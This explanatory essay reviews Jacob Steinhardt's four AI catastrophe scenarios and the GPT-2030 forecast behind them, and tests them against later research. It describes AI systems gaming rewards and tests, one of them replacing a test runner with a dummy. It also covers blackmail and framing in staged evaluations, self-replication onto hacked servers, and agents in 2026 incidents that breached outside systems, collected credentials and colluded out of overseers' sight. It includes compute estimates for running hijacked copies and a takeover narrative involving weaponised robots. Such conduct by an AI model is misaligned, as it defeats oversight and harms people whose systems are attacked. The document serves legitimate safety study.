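# Jacob Steinhardt's "GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives": four scenarios of AI catastrophe

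## The GPT-2030 forecast and the idea of unwanted drives

Jacob Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher who studies how to make AI systems reliable. He is an associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a laboratory that builds tools for examining AI models, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile of one of its former fellows. Steinhardt (2023), in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, set out four scenarios in which a very capable AI system brings about a catastrophe. The post appeared on his blog, Bounded Regret, on 10 November 2023. By catastrophe he meant human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, or the permanent loss of infrastructure that society depends on. The scenarios are these:

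1. A user leaves a model gathering physics facts for weeks, and its tendency to acquire information grows until it hacks other computers and attacks the infrastructure of the people who might stop it.
2. Competing firms train their business systems to be as ruthless as regulators will tolerate, and one system takes power through household robots that carry a hidden weapon.
3. A government releases a self-copying AI hacker against a single target, and faulty copies spread to a large share of the world's computers and phones.
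4. A terrorist group steals a biology model and uses it to engineer a virus deadlier than natural ones.

The scenarios are based on two of Steinhardt's earlier posts. One forecasts what a language model could do in 2030, and the other explains how training can leave a system with persistent tendencies that nobody wanted.

### The forecast of June 2023

Progress in machine learning had surprised Steinhardt before, and he blamed people's habit of taking the best current system and adding whatever improvement feels reasonable. He proposed instead to measure how fast systems had been improving, extend that rate forward, and then look for reasons it might slow down or speed up. He applied this method to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and called the resulting hypothetical model GPT-2030. He gave ranges from the 25th to the 75th percentile for his estimates, but thought they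 were probably too narrow because he had forecast only the main line of development.

Steinhardt started his speed forecast from timings of existing models. In April 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, produced about 370 words a minute, close to the 380 he took as the rate of human thought, while GPT-3.5-turbo produced about 1,200. Larger models run more slowly, but better hardware speeds them up, and after more than ten hours with the data he was still very unsure which effect would be larger. His median forecast for 2030 was 5 times human speed, with a range of 0.5 to 20. An operator could increase the speed further by spreading each copy over more chips, which multiplies its speed by k² but divides total output by k. With k = 5, a model that runs at 5 times human speed would reach 125 times human speed.

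The number of copies follows from the amount of computation used in training, since whoever trains a model still has the hardware afterwards. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. One forward pass, which produces a single token (a word or part of a word), takes 3.5 × 10¹¹. The computation used in training would therefore be enough for about 9 × 10¹¹ passes. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or roughly 500 tokens, those passes amount to 1.8 billion minutes, or about 3,400 years of thinking without sleep. The figure would be more than four times as large in working years of 2,000 hours.

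To carry the sum to 2030, Steinhardt averaged two projections and arrived at a training run of 10²⁸ operations, 33,000 times GPT-3's. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, an empirical rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data, the best model size grows with the square root of the budget. A pass then costs about 180 times more, and the budget buys about 180 times as many passes. GPT-3 had also been four times too large for its budget, which adds another factor of four:

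3,400 × 180 × 4 ≈ 2.5 million human-years.

He then lowered the 180 to 100, because developers may run short of good text to train on. A severe shortage would cut the factor to 8, while heavy use of machine-generated data could raise it to 300. His final estimate was 1.8 million human-years of work, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million. Multiplying his factors gives about 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with the range. At 5 times human speed, 1.8 million copies would each finish a year of human work in 2.4 months.

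Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a developer can average what each copy has learned and send the result to all of them. Steinhardt gave two reasons to expect a million copies learning at once. The training hardware could run about 1.5 million copies at human speed, and a service with 250 million daily users would generate roughly a million person-days of text each day. Converting a million days to years and rounding, he arrived at 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning per day.

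He also expected superhuman coding, hacking and mathematics. For mathematics, he cited Google's Minerva model, which had reached 50% on a set of competition problems, a gain of more than 30 points in a year. He gave even odds that, given five theorems drawn at random from a combinatorics journal, GPT-2030 would prove more of them, and faster, than the median member of a university mathematics faculty. He reasoned that hacking skill would grow with programming skill, and that a model can search far more code for weaknesses than any person can.

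In Steinhardt's forecast, the main constraint on GPT-2030 was how long it could work autonomously. The models of 2023 could reason for a few thousand tokens before they got stuck, and his "very rough" guess was that GPT-2030 would run for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside feedback. At 5 times human speed, that means a human check every several hours. One commenter on the forecast replied that a model able to work reliably for a day across many kinds of task would soon generalise to weeks, months and beyond. This disagreement matters for the first scenario, which requires a model that works unsupervised for weeks.

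### GPT-2030++

For the scenarios Steinhardt assumed something stronger, which he called GPT-2030++. It has seven abilities:

- superhuman programming and hacking;
- superhuman persuasion;
- superhuman conceptual protein design, meaning good hypotheses and help with planning experiments, without the physical work of running them;
- copying itself, given computers to run on;
- passing on what one copy learns to all the others;
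- thinking 5 times as fast as a human;
- human-level planning, decision-making and world-modelling.

The forecast did not support the last item. Steinhardt added it because he assumed AI would eventually reach at least human level in these areas, and his median date for the complete system was 2035. He states two other items more firmly here than he did in June, when he called protein engineering only "potentially" superhuman and said the model might master persuasion if someone applied its mass learning to that purpose.

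### Drives, and where they come from

A system needs more than ability to be dangerous. Steinhardt's account of how it goes wrong depends on the idea of a drive, which is a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes a system or its surroundings towards some outcome. A drive is unwanted if nobody explicitly built it in and it leads to undesired results. A chatbot that states something false has shown a single bad behaviour, but if it holds to the claim when the user objects and tries to convince them, it has a drive. Persistence matters because a persistent pattern can also resist attempts to correct it.

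Steinhardt preferred "drive" to "goal" because behaviour can do great damage without being aimed at anything, like a bull in a china shop. Drives can also come and go, as hunger does when a person eats, or restrain one another, as when a chatbot's training to avoid harm limits its drive to be helpful.

One source of unwanted drives is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training but defeats the measure's purpose. Steinhardt gives examples from 2021 to 2023. Pan and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to keep highway traffic moving quickly, and it blocked the on-ramps. This sped up the highway but made overall traffic worse. Chatbots rewarded for helpfulness helped people do harm. In each case the system needed some ability before it could exploit the measure, so Steinhardt expected new abilities to bring new hacks.

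Such a change could come suddenly. Suppose that human graders score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, while a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if the grader misses the deception and 1 if the grader catches it. If p is the chance of escaping notice, deception scores better on average than honesty when 6.5p + (1 − p) exceeds 6, which requires p to be above about 91%. An increase in a model's success rate from 90% to 92% would therefore change training from discouraging any deception to rewarding constant deception. Because the odds vary from question to question, Steinhardt expected deception to rise steeply in practice rather than jump all at once.

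Drives can also arise where they earn no reward. A system that learns a sub-skill for a complex task may also use it where it serves no purpose. Cats, for example, evolved to hunt to survive, but well-fed house cats still kill birds. Steinhardt's AI example was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Sydney tried at length to convince a user that the year was 2022, and threatened people who revealed its hidden instructions. He suggested that a useful disposition to correct misinformation had combined with manipulative tactics learned from internet text. This was a guess based on one chatbot's transcripts, and he conceded that such drives were hard to study systematically. The best measurements he had were of behavior in single answers, which he called "tendencies" to distinguish it from drives. For instance, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that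 models above about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) increasingly agreed with whatever view the user expressed.

### Why most drives should stay limited

Steinhardt thought training should usually teach a model to limit each drive, much as thirst ends with drinking, because a model trained on varied tasks loses reward if one drive dominates its behaviour. He named three exceptions. Some drives, such as modelling the world or convincing people of the system's value, are so broadly useful that training never penalises them. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, can remove a limit that the broader training taught. Finally, a rarely active drive may escape correction because it happened to help whenever it appeared. For example, a drive to stop harmful information from spreading could help a chatbot in training and later lead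 it to threaten users.

An unlimited drive is dangerous because resources help with almost any goal. Even discovering new facts about physics goes faster with more computers and laboratory equipment. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that very different goals share intermediate steps, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Steinhardt calls these steps convergent instrumental subgoals.

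This step requires more of a system than the definition of a drive does. A pattern of behaviour that aims at nothing has no subgoals, and a system seeks resources to serve a drive only if it can foresee that they would help. That foresight is the planning and world-modelling that Steinhardt added to the forecast as an assumption. He had the least evidence for this ability, and without it his argument predicts persistent nuisances like Sydney rather than systems that seize computers.

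### How misuse makes misalignment worse

Steinhardt argued that misuse makes misalignment worse. Misuse means that people use a system for harmful ends, and misalignment means that the system behaves in ways its developers do not intend, even when they try to control it. Someone training a model for a cyberattack like North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures would reward it for infecting machines and copying itself, which would give it aggressive drives that ordinary chatbot training would not. People with harmful purposes are also likely to take fewer precautions. He thought it likely, though not certain, that careful developers could solve misalignment with enough work, so more of the danger would come from careless ones.

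Steinhardt's evidence was thin. He noted that Sydney behaved much worse than GPT-4 and attributed the difference to poorer development practice, but comparing two products cannot isolate the cause.

### Experiments since 2025

Researchers can now produce unwanted generalisation on purpose. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

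Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the test to eight areas of advice, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For each area they generated 6,000 questions with correct, plainly wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on one kind of answer in one area, then asked it 44 test questions. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, which they defined as malicious intent towards people or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, while the correct answers produced none. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports the same effect in a small open model, OLMo 3 7B. Over 95% of its answers were aligned before fine-tuning, but more than 40% were misaligned after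 training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education.

Reward alone is enough to cause the effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers. Their grader favoured wrong answers, and misalignment grew during training. This is close to Steinhardt's prediction that a developer rewards one narrow thing and gets a broad pattern of behaviour that nobody specified.

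However, the mechanism looks different from the one Steinhardt stressed, since giving bad advice about brakes is hardly a sub-skill of robbing banks. Inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a feature, a recurring pattern of internal activity, that responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and damping it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned copies. They infer that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give them, along with those characters' other traits. Steinhardt had offered a similar explanation for one episode, in which Sydney declared its love to a journalist, but only as a side remark.

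Most of these tests grade single answers, so they measure tendencies in Steinhardt's sense but don't show how persistent the pattern is. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it with 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to be cautious about such quick repairs. They trained another open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it from a relapse. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared and the model could relapse.

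Some evidence supports the claim that varied training keeps drives in check. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six small models on harmful advice, with ordinary chat making up half of the training data. Only one became significantly misaligned, at 18%. But diluting the harmful data doesn't always prevent misalignment. In the OpenAI experiments, health answers still caused mild misalignment when a quarter of them were wrong, while code had to be three-quarters wrong to do so.

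Studies of reward hacking have produced conflicting results. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it more often gave confident answers that required tools it did not have and removed safety checks that blocked its task. Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported much broader effects, including sabotage of safety research, in models that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments. Outside groups have since tried to reproduce this with open models.

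Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and hinted in the prompt at ways to cheat. They scored misalignment by averaging ten measures, including one from a staged situation where the model can blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and one from a situation where it can frame a colleague to enlarge its own role. As the model learned to cheat, its misalignment score rose to between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much but stayed about as well behaved as models that had never cheated.

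So the same rewarded behaviour can spread or stay contained, depending on what the model has learned to associate with it, a factor missing from Steinhardt's account. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach models beforehand that reward hacking is acceptable, using some 56,000 synthetic documents. The models then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat they scored worse than before, rising from 0.37 to 0.55. A developer who asked such a model about its attitudes would have been wrongly reassured.

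*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that models of 7 to 120 billion parameters cheated reliably but became misaligned unevenly. Among models whose prompts described the cheats, even the worst runs averaged only 4.0% to 6.4% across the misalignment tests. Rates on single tests went far higher, and one small model that had also been trained on documents about cheating framed its colleague in 71% of trials.

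Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no misalignment beyond the cheating itself. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of programming environments without telling the models that cheats existed. Both learned to cheat widely, and GPT-OSS even replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Training did not change either model's score on the Anthropic team's six misalignment tests. In unfamiliar settings, the models often tried one exploit and gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks, with at most a light drive to use them. In Steinhardt's terms, this is a collection of behaviours without the persistence that his scenarios need.

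The choice of model does not fully explain the disagreement, because Yudelson and Ivanov could make both of their models broadly misaligned by fine-tuning on bad examples. They suspect that documents about reward hacking teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single, sinister trait. That cannot be the full explanation either, since Jose and Stastny saw misalignment in runs without such documents, although their prompts did describe the cheats.

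Steinhardt's claim about misuse has had less direct testing, since none of these teams trained a model to attack a real target. The closest evidence comes from "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI trains to answer every request, as a malicious user would want. The helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% on the misalignment test before Wang and colleagues gave it any bad examples. About half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to someone who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. When a grader rewarded wrong answers, the helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the version with safety training. But fine-tuning on examples of bad advice affected GPT-4o about equally with and without safety training.

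## Scenarios 1 and 3: AI that copies itself onto other people's computers

In Scenarios 1 and 3, an AI system breaks into other people's computers and runs more copies of itself on them. Both scenarios depend on how much computing power a hacker could seize, which Steinhardt estimated in an appendix.

### Scenario 1: a search for facts that does not stop

The story begins with a developer training a model to look things up when this would help with a task. For safety, the developer also trains it to do so only when a user asks or implies that it should. The model acquires a drive to gather information, which the right request can activate. After release, a user asks the model for all the information it can find about physics. The model stops after five or ten facts, but the user eventually gets it to continue in a loop and leaves it running for several weeks.

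A language model chooses each token based on the text so far, including its own earlier output. After weeks in the loop, most of that text shows the model gathering information, and Steinhardt supposes that this pattern becomes stronger than the safety training. The model then works out that more computing power would speed up the search, so it hacks into machines with GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and starts thousands of copies of itself. It also breaks into surveillance cameras and messaging servers for more information.

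The drive for information has now led the model to two of the convergent subgoals, acquiring resources and preserving itself. The model predicts that people will try to shut it down, so it disrupts power grids, communication networks and defence systems before they can. Its copies keep finding new security holes, monitor human plans through the hacked sensors, and spread propaganda to win allies. They might use hacked drones and human helpers to assassinate world leaders. Steinhardt argued that humanity could not count on surviving, though he did not claim that it would lose.

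The attack on infrastructure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scenario. The copies run on hacked machines that need electricity, and they get information through the networks they are disrupting. The model would have to cut off its opponents' power and networks while keeping its own, and the attack would also reveal its presence to everyone.

A commenter on the post asked how one user's session could change the model as a whole, when millions of other conversations should average it out. The scenario works even if the model's weights stay the same, because the drive grows in that session's context, the text the model is working from.

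The same commenter pointed out that if one user can cause this, a system with a hundred million users should produce ten thousand such cases at once. This objection is stronger, because if long loops regularly led to hacking, the developer would probably see milder cases first and could retrain the model. The scenario therefore works only if the failure is rare or gets worse too quickly for early warnings to help.

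### Do long sessions change what a model pursues?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested a mild version of the mechanism, which they call goal drift, by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each model the lasting goal of reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, but told it to pursue profit temporarily first. The longer a model had pursued profit, the worse it usually was at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, drifted only minimally after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens.

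To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking history with filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages to the model but replaced its replies with meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that models imitate the behaviour they see in their own history, as Steinhardt supposed. But most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

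Newer models resist goal drift better than older ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in recent models over 30 rounds of pressure to abandon their goal. But when a model took over a session in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, it often continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests.

Trained limits can also weaken. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models followed instructions less reliably as the context grew, and even trained safety behaviour weakened when the context was very long. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes a thread on Moltbook, an online community of AI agents, in which one agent posted steps for destroying civilisation and later participants neither corrected nor reported it. One thread is not enough evidence to conclude that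 the accumulated text caused their silence.

These tests are short compared with the scenario. A model working at 5 times human speed produces about 42 tokens a second, so it would produce 90,000 tokens in 36 minutes and about 75 million in three weeks. The models in the trading tests also drifted towards a goal that was already in their instructions or messages, and none developed a new one.

Another commenter saw a contradiction in Steinhardt's mechanism. A model that continues a pattern should keep collecting facts as before, but hacking a data centre breaks the pattern. The trading results partly support this objection, since imitation made the models less flexible. A capable planner might continue the pattern at a more general level, still seeking information but inventing new ways to find it. But then the long context explains only why the model keeps seeking information, and the new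 strategy has to come from the human-level planning that Steinhardt assumed.

### How many copies could it run?

Steinhardt wanted to know whether a hacker could run thousands of copies of the model, because 2,600 copies at human speed would do 50 years of thinking in a week. He assumed that the model needs at most 10¹⁴ operations per token, about 100 times his estimate for GPT-4, and that humans think at 4 tokens a second. One copy at human speed then needs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (FLOP/s), and 2,500 copies need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the hacker needs roughly 1,000 of them.

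Steinhardt thought Google, Amazon and Microsoft guarded their largest data centres too well, so he looked at smaller companies. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, had at least 3,500 H100s, so 30% of its chips would have been enough. He expected 1% of a future data centre to be enough.

The figure of 4 tokens a second is a mistake. Steinhardt took it from his own forecast, *What will GPT 2030 look like*, which gives 500 tokens a minute, or about 8.3 a second. Correcting this halves the number of copies to 1,200. But 10¹⁴ operations was a deliberately high limit, and using the forecast's median of 1.6 × 10¹³ instead raises the number to 7,500.

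Current models need far fewer operations. GPT-3 used two operations per parameter for each token. By the same rule, Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, uses 5.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that this model can break into a weakly protected server and install itself there. Qwen3.6-27B is much less capable than GPT-2030++, so the last row of the table shows what is possible with a weaker hacker.

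| Assumptions | Operations per token | Tokens per second | Copies on 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's appendix | 10¹⁴ | 4 | 2,500 |
| Same model, corrected speed | 10¹⁴ | 8.3 | 1,200 |
| Forecast's median model, corrected speed | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 8.3 | 7,500 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, corrected speed | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 8.3 | 2.2 million |

Data centres have grown as Steinhardt expected. CoreWeave told investors in 2025 that it was running more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres at the end of 2024. If each is as fast as an H100, 1% of them would provide 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough to run 3,000 copies even with the largest model and the corrected speed. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, so about 400 of them could replace the original 1,000.

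All these calculations assume that every chip runs at its maximum rate, and they leave out memory. At two operations per parameter, a model that needs 10¹⁴ operations per token has 50 trillion parameters. At the usual two bytes each, the parameters take up 100 terabytes, but 1,000 H100s have only 80 terabytes of memory. Even if the hacker compressed the model to fit, the 2,500 "copies" would be parallel sessions sharing one set of weights, and switching off the cluster would stop them all. Moving 100 terabytes out of a data centre unnoticed would also be difficult.

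### The botnet sum

The alternative to a data centre is a botnet, a network of hacked computers under one controller. The systems engineers Steinhardt consulted were sceptical of this route and found the data-centre one more plausible. Most home computers are too small to hold even one copy of such a model, so many machines would have to share the work and exchange data constantly. The engineers expected this to make the hardware about 1,000 times less efficient than specialised chips. That raises the requirement from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, a tenth of Steinhardt's estimate of the world's total in 2023.

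Steinhardt compared several large networks:

- Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to science, reached 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak.
- Smominru, a botnet that mined cryptocurrency, had about 3 × 10¹⁶. He thought a very good hacker might build one 30 times as large.
- A botnet of 10 million ordinary computers, each giving up 10% of its capacity, would have 3 × 10¹⁵.

He assumed that 30% of those 10 million computers would have AI chips capable of 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2030, for a total of 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. This was his highest estimate, and it still falls short by a factor of 11. He suggested that a larger botnet, smaller distilled copies or more efficient software could close the gap.

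The gap is actually wider, because the estimate of 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s uses the full capacity of each machine, although Steinhardt had allowed only 10% in the calculation just before it. At 10%, the botnet has 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. After the 1,000-fold loss and with the corrected thinking speed, it can run about 11 copies of the largest model.

The copies would also be slow. One engineer expected each token to take a second or more. One second per token is about an eighth of human speed and a fortieth of the speed Steinhardt assumed for GPT-2030++. Scenario 1 requires the copies to react to human plans faster than people make them, and copies this slow could not.

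A model small enough to fit on one machine, however, avoids most of the 1,000-fold loss. Air and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B is within the size range for high-end consumer graphics cards. The botnet is therefore practical if much smaller models become skilled enough, as Scenario 3 assumes.

### Scenario 3: a cyberweapon that loses its limits

In Scenario 3, a government uses a language model to attack a large but clearly defined target. The model runs copies of itself on the computers it has hacked, and the copies look for more machines to attack. Because these machines vary in power, the government trains the model to make distilled versions of itself (smaller models that imitate it) and to choose suitable targets for each. This training directly rewards the model for acquiring computing resources and copying itself, so the model develops drives to do both. Steinhardt had already compared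 a rogue system to a virus in *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse*.

The government also builds in measures to confine the attack to its target, but distillation damages them, and some copies spread to any machine they can reach. Copies that stay within the limits run out of machines to infect, so the faulty ones soon outnumber them. The faulty strain infects a large share of the world's computers and smartphones and brings down digital infrastructure. When people build new devices, it finds new flaws in them and infects them too, so humanity permanently loses the use of digital devices.

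This route to disaster assumes less about the model's motives than Scenario 1 does. No copy has to foresee a shutdown or plan against humanity, because selection favours the copies that spread fastest. A single faulty copy could be enough to start the process. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one copy would become more than eight billion in 33 hours, provided there were enough vulnerable machines.

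Steinhardt did not explain why distillation would damage the limits and leave the hacking skill intact. This could happen if the smaller models learned mostly from examples of successful attacks, with few examples of the large model holding back. But a model small enough for a phone would probably lose hacking skill too, and the strain needs that skill to keep finding new flaws. Larger copies in data centres could find the flaws and pass them to the small ones, though defenders could then concentrate on the data centres.

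A computer security researcher gave Steinhardt a very wide range for how large a botnet could get. The researcher pointed to Slammer, a worm that infected a large number of machines very quickly in 2003, but thought security had generally improved since. It might now be impossible to infect a large fraction of all computers, or a strong enough attack might still do it.

The least supported step is the claim that the loss would be permanent. The strain would have to keep breaking into every new design forever, including devices that people built and tested without any connection to the infected network. Defenders could use AI to find flaws first. The strain also needs working computers and electricity to survive, so the selection that favours fast spreading should eventually favour copies that leave their hosts running.

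### Experiments on self-replication

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports the first tests in which AI systems completed the whole process of copying themselves. One system, the open model Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the target machine.

Air and colleagues made the models break in first. Each target was a server with one deliberate weakness and no further defences. Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy of itself in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. The researchers also tested commercial models, which cannot reach their own weights and so installed an open model instead. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, but refused the task in 46 of 82 runs.

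Copies could make further copies. In one trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread through servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. The researchers then stopped it. In a separate series of trials with a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

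For an outbreak to grow, each copy must produce more than one new copy on average. At a success rate of 33%, each copy needs more than three suitable targets, and at 6% it needs about 17. Suitable targets are scarce because each must have a powerful GPU, be reachable from the internet and have a flaw the model can exploit. Air and colleagues gave the model each target's address, and they think finding such machines would likely be the bottleneck outside the laboratory.

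The tests therefore support the copying step in both scenarios, though only with small models and weak targets. Every copy had the full weights of the original, so the tests did not examine whether distillation would remove a model's limits. They also measured only whether models could copy themselves, not whether they would try without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by December 2025.

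### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered outside systems. All the incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, which the companies ran without their usual safeguards.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents entered parts of OpenAI's own research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. Of these, 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

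Most agents already had the correct answer to their task but continued for days because they wrongly believed the scorer would reject it. OpenAI blamed reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had solved.

Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. The goal of the exercise was to find a hidden piece of information. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's first explanation was that Claude had mostly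 acted on a false belief about whether the environment was real, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

After a longer investigation, Anthropic revised this view. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. In the case that worried the company most, researchers replayed the session with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

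These incidents support the middle of Scenario 1, in which a narrow task leads a model to take access that nobody gave it. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and other access that might be useful to the group. The incidents also answer part of the objection about simultaneous cases, since hundreds of agents misbehaved at the same time. The warning signs came early, as that objection predicts, but people at OpenAI who saw some of them in late May did not recognise how serious they were.

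Steinhardt rejected a version of Scenario 1 in which the model takes over its developer's data centre, because he expected safeguards there to expose it. He may have been too confident in those safeguards. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and the alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July, more than a week after the attacks on outside systems began.

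The start and end of Scenario 1 have less support. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system increased during training, which then reinforced them. This fits Steinhardt's general account of reward hacking better than the idea that a harmless loop overwhelms a well-trained model. Anthropic's runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, well short of several weeks, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. Neither company describes a model copying its own weights to outside machines or attacking infrastructure to avoid being shut down.

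Another objection from the forum was that an agent could not control its copies well enough to keep them from going rogue and attracting attention. In Scenario 1 the drive exists only in the context, so a fresh copy would not have it unless the first agent passed on its history or instructions. The trading experiments suggest that some models would then adopt the drive and others would not. In the OpenAI incident, the agents divided up work and often followed one another's requests, but they also got in each other's way. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. This disorder would hinder the coordinated campaign in Scenario 1 more than the outbreak in Scenario 3, where each copy only has to spread.

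## Scenarios 2 and 4: ruthless business systems and an engineered virus

Scenarios 2 and 4 unfold more slowly than the computer attacks in the other two. Steinhardt expected Scenario 2 to take months to years, and the terrorists in Scenario 4 work for two years. Both also depend on making something physical, household robots in Scenario 2 and a virus in Scenario 4. Even if the AI system can think fast and copy itself, someone has to run experiments and handle materials, and people may not notice what this work is for.

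### Scenario 2: competition rewards ruthlessness

In the story, AI systems earn large sums for their owners by selling useful skills or by doing research that leads to new products. Firms also start to delegate business decisions to them, because the systems can take in more data than people can. Developers train the systems to obey the law and avoid harm, and regulators punish firms that break the rules. But safety trades off against how "cutthroat" a system is, and successful owners make theirs as ruthless as they can without causing obvious problems.

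Steinhardt expected this training to produce four drives. Owners want the first two, making money and disempowering competitors, so they reward them directly. The other two, finding creative ways around rules and persuading people that the system is good, help the firm avoid regulation. Persuasion also helps the system get its proposals adopted inside the firm. Because the system can test its messages on millions of users at once, it becomes very good at convincing its owners and the public that ruthless actions serve the greater good.

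Eventually one firm goes too far, and its system plans to eliminate all competitors. It sets up businesses in robotics, miniaturisation, chemical engineering and manufacturing, which together produce very cheap household robots. People buy hundreds of millions of them. Each robot contains a hidden means of control and a disguised mechanism for making a deadly toxin. Once the robots are in most homes, the system uses them as an army. It eliminates rival firms, treats anyone who resists as another competitor, and takes most of the world's resources to earn more money.

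Scenario 2 assumes less about the training process than Scenario 1 does, because the owners reward the drives on purpose and only the extreme form is unwanted. It also resembles the failures of current models. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on ways the arrival of advanced AI could end badly, calls these failures "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model pursues its assigned task in the wrong way but does not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. The business systems fit this description because a system that eliminates its rivals is still doing a version of its job.

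Economic competition could make AI systems ruthless even if the scenario's armed takeover is impossible, so the two claims need separate evidence. Nearly all the experiments concern the first claim.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for approval. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

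After training, El and Zou compared each model with its original version on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for the second method.

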